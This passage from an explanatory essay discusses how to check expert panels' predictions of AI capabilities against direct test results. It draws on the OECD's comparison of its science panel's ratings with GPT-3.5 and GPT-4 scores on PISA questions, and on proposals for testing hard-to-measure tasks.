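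The organiser can also use the success rates from the test to adjust the panel's ratings of other tasks. Suppose the same experts rate 60 harder tasks, giving 30 of them a 25% chance of success, 20 a 50% chance and ten a 75% chance. Taken at face value, these ratings imply 25 successes. Replacing them with the test's success rates gives 12 + 14 + 9, or 35. This correction assumes that the experts are pessimistic in the same way about the new tasks, which may not be true. It is also imprecise, since seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

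### Explaining a match or a miss

A correct rating doesn't necessarily show that the expert understands the system, and an incorrect one doesn't necessarily show the opposite.

| Rating and result | Another possible explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says yes, system succeeds | The expert remembered a published result on nearly the same task | See whether the expert does as well on tasks unlike any published test |
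| Expert says yes, system fails | The expert imagined a better tool or more preparation | Ask what the expert had in mind, then test that version |
| Expert says no, system succeeds | The system had seen the answer during training | Change the names and numbers in the task and run it again |
| Expert says no, system fails | The system couldn't read the picture or enter its answer | Give it the same information in another form |

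The last problem is common with tests written for people. The OECD points out that such tests assume abilities that most people share, such as short-term memory and object recognition. A system that lacks one of these abilities may fail an arithmetic question without being bad at arithmetic, and an expert who predicted the failure may have been right for the wrong reason.

Even a well-run comparison can only check ratings on tasks that can be tested, but organisers most need ratings for tasks that are hard to test. Experts find it easier to rate tasks that resemble existing benchmarks, as the OECD's literacy items did, so a panel is probably more accurate on testable tasks than on others. Organisers can reduce this problem by building tests for a few of the hard-to-test tasks, even if testing all of them would be too expensive.

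### The OECD's check on its science panel

The OECD has made a small comparison of this kind. Its experts rated AI on PISA science questions in 2022. The following year, it commissioned researchers to test OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PISA reading, mathematics and science questions. Sixteen science questions appeared in both exercises, and the OECD compared the experts' average rating of each with GPT-3.5's result.

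| | GPT-3.5 succeeded | GPT-3.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating above 50% | 11 | 2 |
| Average rating below 50% | 1 | 2 |

The experts were right about 13 of the 16 questions, or 81%. The OECD concluded that experts can correctly assess the state of the art, although they are uncertain about many things. Sixteen questions are too few to establish this. Someone who said yes to every question would have been right about 12, one fewer than the panel. If the panel had given its three low ratings to questions at random, it would have caught at least two of the four failures about 14% of the time.

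However, scoring each rating as simply right or wrong treats an uncertain rating as a firm prediction. The three misses had average ratings of 47%, 55% and 62%, and the first two fall in the 40% to 60% range that the OECD counts as uncertain. If a rating of 62% is a probability of success, AI should fail 38% of the questions with that rating.

One can allow for this by squaring the difference between each rating and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A question rated 62% that GPT-3.5 failed gets a penalty of 0.62², or 0.38. The three misses add up to 0.97. Someone who rated all 16 questions at 75%, the share that GPT-3.5 actually solved, would have a total penalty of 3.00. The panel did better than this if its other 13 ratings had an average penalty below about 0.16, which corresponds to 61% confidence in the correct outcome. It probably did, since the OECD describes the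 ratings of the other solved questions as high. The comparison is also a demanding one, because nobody could have known the 75% figure in advance. The panel therefore seems to have known something about which questions were hard for AI, but it's difficult to say how much.

The experts also rated a different kind of system from the one the researchers tested. They had imagined a system developed for the test, whereas GPT-3.5 was a general model that nobody had adapted to PISA. A specially developed system might have solved the two questions that the panel expected AI to solve but GPT-3.5 did not, in which case the panel's ratings of those questions were correct for the system it had imagined.

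The OECD took the questions from examples it had released from the 2006 and 2015 rounds of PISA, so GPT-3.5's training data may have included some of the answers, which could have raised its score. The experts gave their ratings before the trial, so the result could not have influenced them.

The model's release date is also unclear. The OECD's chapter on the comparison says that GPT-3.5 came out in March 2022, before the panel's work, but the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* gives November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. If the researchers used a later version, they compared the ratings with a model that didn't exist when the experts answered. Recording the exact version would have avoided this doubt.

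### GPT on reading, science and mathematics

The wider trials covered more questions than the 16 above. The reading and science results below come from the same OECD page. The mathematics results come from the OECD's *Putting AI to the test*, which also reports that both models beat the average student in reading and science.

| Subject | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | Below both models |
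| Science | 66% | 84% | Below both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The science panel's average rating was 61%, close to GPT-3.5's 66%. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 23 points above the panel's rating. The panel may have judged the technology of 2022 quite well, but its rating was out of date by the time the OECD published it. A later test can show that such a panel was wrong only if the testers use a system from the period the panel was rating.

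The OECD's numeracy panel, which split into two camps, gave AI a combined rating of 66% on the adult numeracy test. GPT-3.5 later solved only 35% of the PISA mathematics questions. No OECD panel rated AI on PISA mathematics, but the two tests seem roughly comparable in difficulty for people. The average student solves 51% of the PISA questions, and the OECD gives the average adult an expected score of 57% on the numeracy test. The low PISA result supports the pessimists' doubts about general systems. It is much weaker evidence about the optimists' view, because nobody had trained GPT-3.5 specially on similar questions.

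An earlier direct test also showed a weakness in mathematics. The OECD describes a 2020 study led by Daniel Hendrycks, who later became one of the numeracy panel's four specialists. His team ran language models on 57 tests, from elementary to university level. Most models did little better than guessing, and the largest version of GPT-3 averaged 44%. It did worst in subjects requiring calculation, such as mathematics and physics, and in subjects involving human values, such as law. The 2021 panel therefore had evidence that numeracy was the harder subject for the model many of them had in mind, and their ratings put literacy 14 points ahead of numeracy.

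Direct tests can also give conflicting results. *ChatGPT and PISA*, an article by Schleicher from the OECD's education directorate, reports mathematics figures of 28% for March 2022 and 46% for March 2023. That is a gain of 18 points, whereas the table shows a gain of five. The article's science figures, 65% and 85%, are within a point of those in the table. Different questions, prompts or marking rules could each explain the gap in mathematics.

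Estimates of progress depend heavily on which of these figures is used. If AI gains five points every few months, it would need two or three more gains of that size to catch up with students. On Schleicher's figures, it had nearly caught up already. An organiser who wants to use a direct test as the standard for a panel should therefore have a second team repeat part of it. If two teams get results 10 points apart with the same model, a panel whose rating differs from the test result by 10 points may not be wrong.

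### The prediction for 2026

In 2021 the OECD also asked its 11 experts what AI would be able to do in 2026. According to the OECD, most expected it to be able to answer every question in the adult literacy test. Three experts had been more cautious in 2016, predicting that in 2026 AI would solve 91% of the questions at Level 3 and 80% of those at Level 4 and above.

The OECD's direct trials used PISA questions, so they can't show which prediction was right. GPT-4 scored 85% in PISA reading in 2023, but AI has improved a great deal since then, and a current model would probably answer nearly all the literacy questions correctly. It is harder to guess whether it would get all 57 right, and a single error in the marking key would rule out a perfect score.

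The prediction is also less extreme than it sounds, because the majority vote again counted likely successes as certain. An expert who gave AI a 90% chance on each of the 57 questions would expect it to get about 51 right, but that score would contradict the published prediction.

It may be impossible to tell which of the two predictions is more accurate on the hardest texts. There are only 12 questions at Level 4 and above, so 80% means about ten of them and 100% means 12. A system that solved 11 would be about equally close to both. The experts rated each question separately, so the OECD could learn more by comparing those ratings with the results. But if the system solves every question, the most optimistic experts will score best, and the comparison can't show who knew which questions were difficult.

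Testing an older system would reveal more about the quality of the panel. Google published BERT, one of the language models behind the rise in literacy ratings, so researchers can still run it. A team could train BERT, or another published model from before December 2021, on reading questions like those in the test and see which of the 57 test questions it answers. This would come close to answering the question put to the panel, without the hindsight of an expert looking back at 2021. The team would have to avoid newer training methods, which may be difficult for people who have spent years learning them.

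### Why the OECD turned to test results

The OECD knew about direct tests when it chose expert panels. Baret and colleagues explain that most direct tests measured narrow tasks, and that nobody had combined them into broader areas of ability that policy makers would understand. The tests also left out skills important for people, and many couldn't be used to compare people with machines. Asking experts about human tests seemed to solve all these problems.

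The cost of the panels and the disagreement in their ratings were reasons to turn to direct tests. Baret and colleagues give two more. A huge and growing number of these tests already existed, and the experts kept citing test results to justify their ratings. It seemed simpler to use the results themselves.

This argument is strong where a published test closely resembles the task. It is weaker elsewhere, because the experts also had to judge what test results implied for a different task, and their disagreements about numeracy were over this judgement. Without the panel, someone else would still have to make it. The OECD gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning. It says nobody really knows whether this score means that AI is ready for use throughout the economy.

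The OECD therefore now asks its experts to help choose tests and interpret the results. Experts have rated benchmarks for validity, consistency and fairness, and have also rated formal evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency, and LNE, its French counterpart, on the same criteria. The OECD also analysed how far these raters agreed. Judging a test instead of a system gives experts something definite to examine, as a translator has with a finished translation. But they can still be too strict or misunderstand the question, so an organiser needs the same safeguards as before.

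The new method's ratings are harder to check than the old ones. A researcher can test a panel's claim that AI can answer a question about a bar chart by running a system on that question. But when a group of experts places language models at level 3 of 5 for language, no single result can show that the experts are wrong, because each level covers many abilities and a system needs only most of them to reach it.

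One solution would be for the experts to write, for each level, ten tasks that a system at that level should complete and ten that it should fail. Other researchers could then run a system on the 20 tasks for its rated level. If it completed most of the tasks it was expected to fail, either the rating or the description of the level would need to change. The OECD hopes that its framework will lead to new tests of this general kind, which it calls "a PISA for AI".

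### Where ratings are still needed

The OECD never gave up ratings completely, as it expects to need them where direct results are missing. Results may be missing because researchers have little interest in automating a task whose practical or economic value isn't clear, or because the task is obviously beyond current technology. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that there is little benchmark data on social reasoning or physical dexterity. The expert surveys that the OECD plans could help fill this gap.

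If a task has no test only because nobody has made one, the organiser may be able to make a small one. The OECD gives negotiating a service contract as an example of a human task that people wonder if AI could handle. The organiser could ask experienced negotiators to play the other side in 20 simulated negotiations, and have the panel predict beforehand which ones the system would complete on acceptable terms. Twenty cases wouldn't measure the panel's accuracy precisely, but they could reveal a large error, such as the panel expecting the system to fail almost every time when it usually succeeds.

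A test of the whole task is much less useful if the task is clearly out of reach. The OECD's other examples include placing a tile on a roof and managing a classroom of rowdy children. If every robot fails to tile a roof, an expert who says robots can't do it is right every time but may have no idea how far the robots are from succeeding. The organiser can instead divide the job into steps, such as carrying a tile up a ladder, finding its position and fixing it in place, and ask experts which steps a robot would complete most often. Researchers can test the steps separately even if no robot can do the whole job. Experts who correctly rank them by success rate show some understanding of the problem, although they may still misjudge how hard it is to combine the steps.

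Records of how people use AI can suggest which ratings to check first. An analysis discussed in the OECD's report on the indicators linked millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to tasks in O*NET, a US database of occupations. The OECD objects that the analysis covers only chatbot conversations and wasn't meant to compare AI with the full range of human abilities used at work. Frequent use also doesn't show that the answers are good, since people may ask for a draft that they expect to rewrite. But if a panel says that AI can't do a task that thousands of people give it every day, the organiser should test that task.
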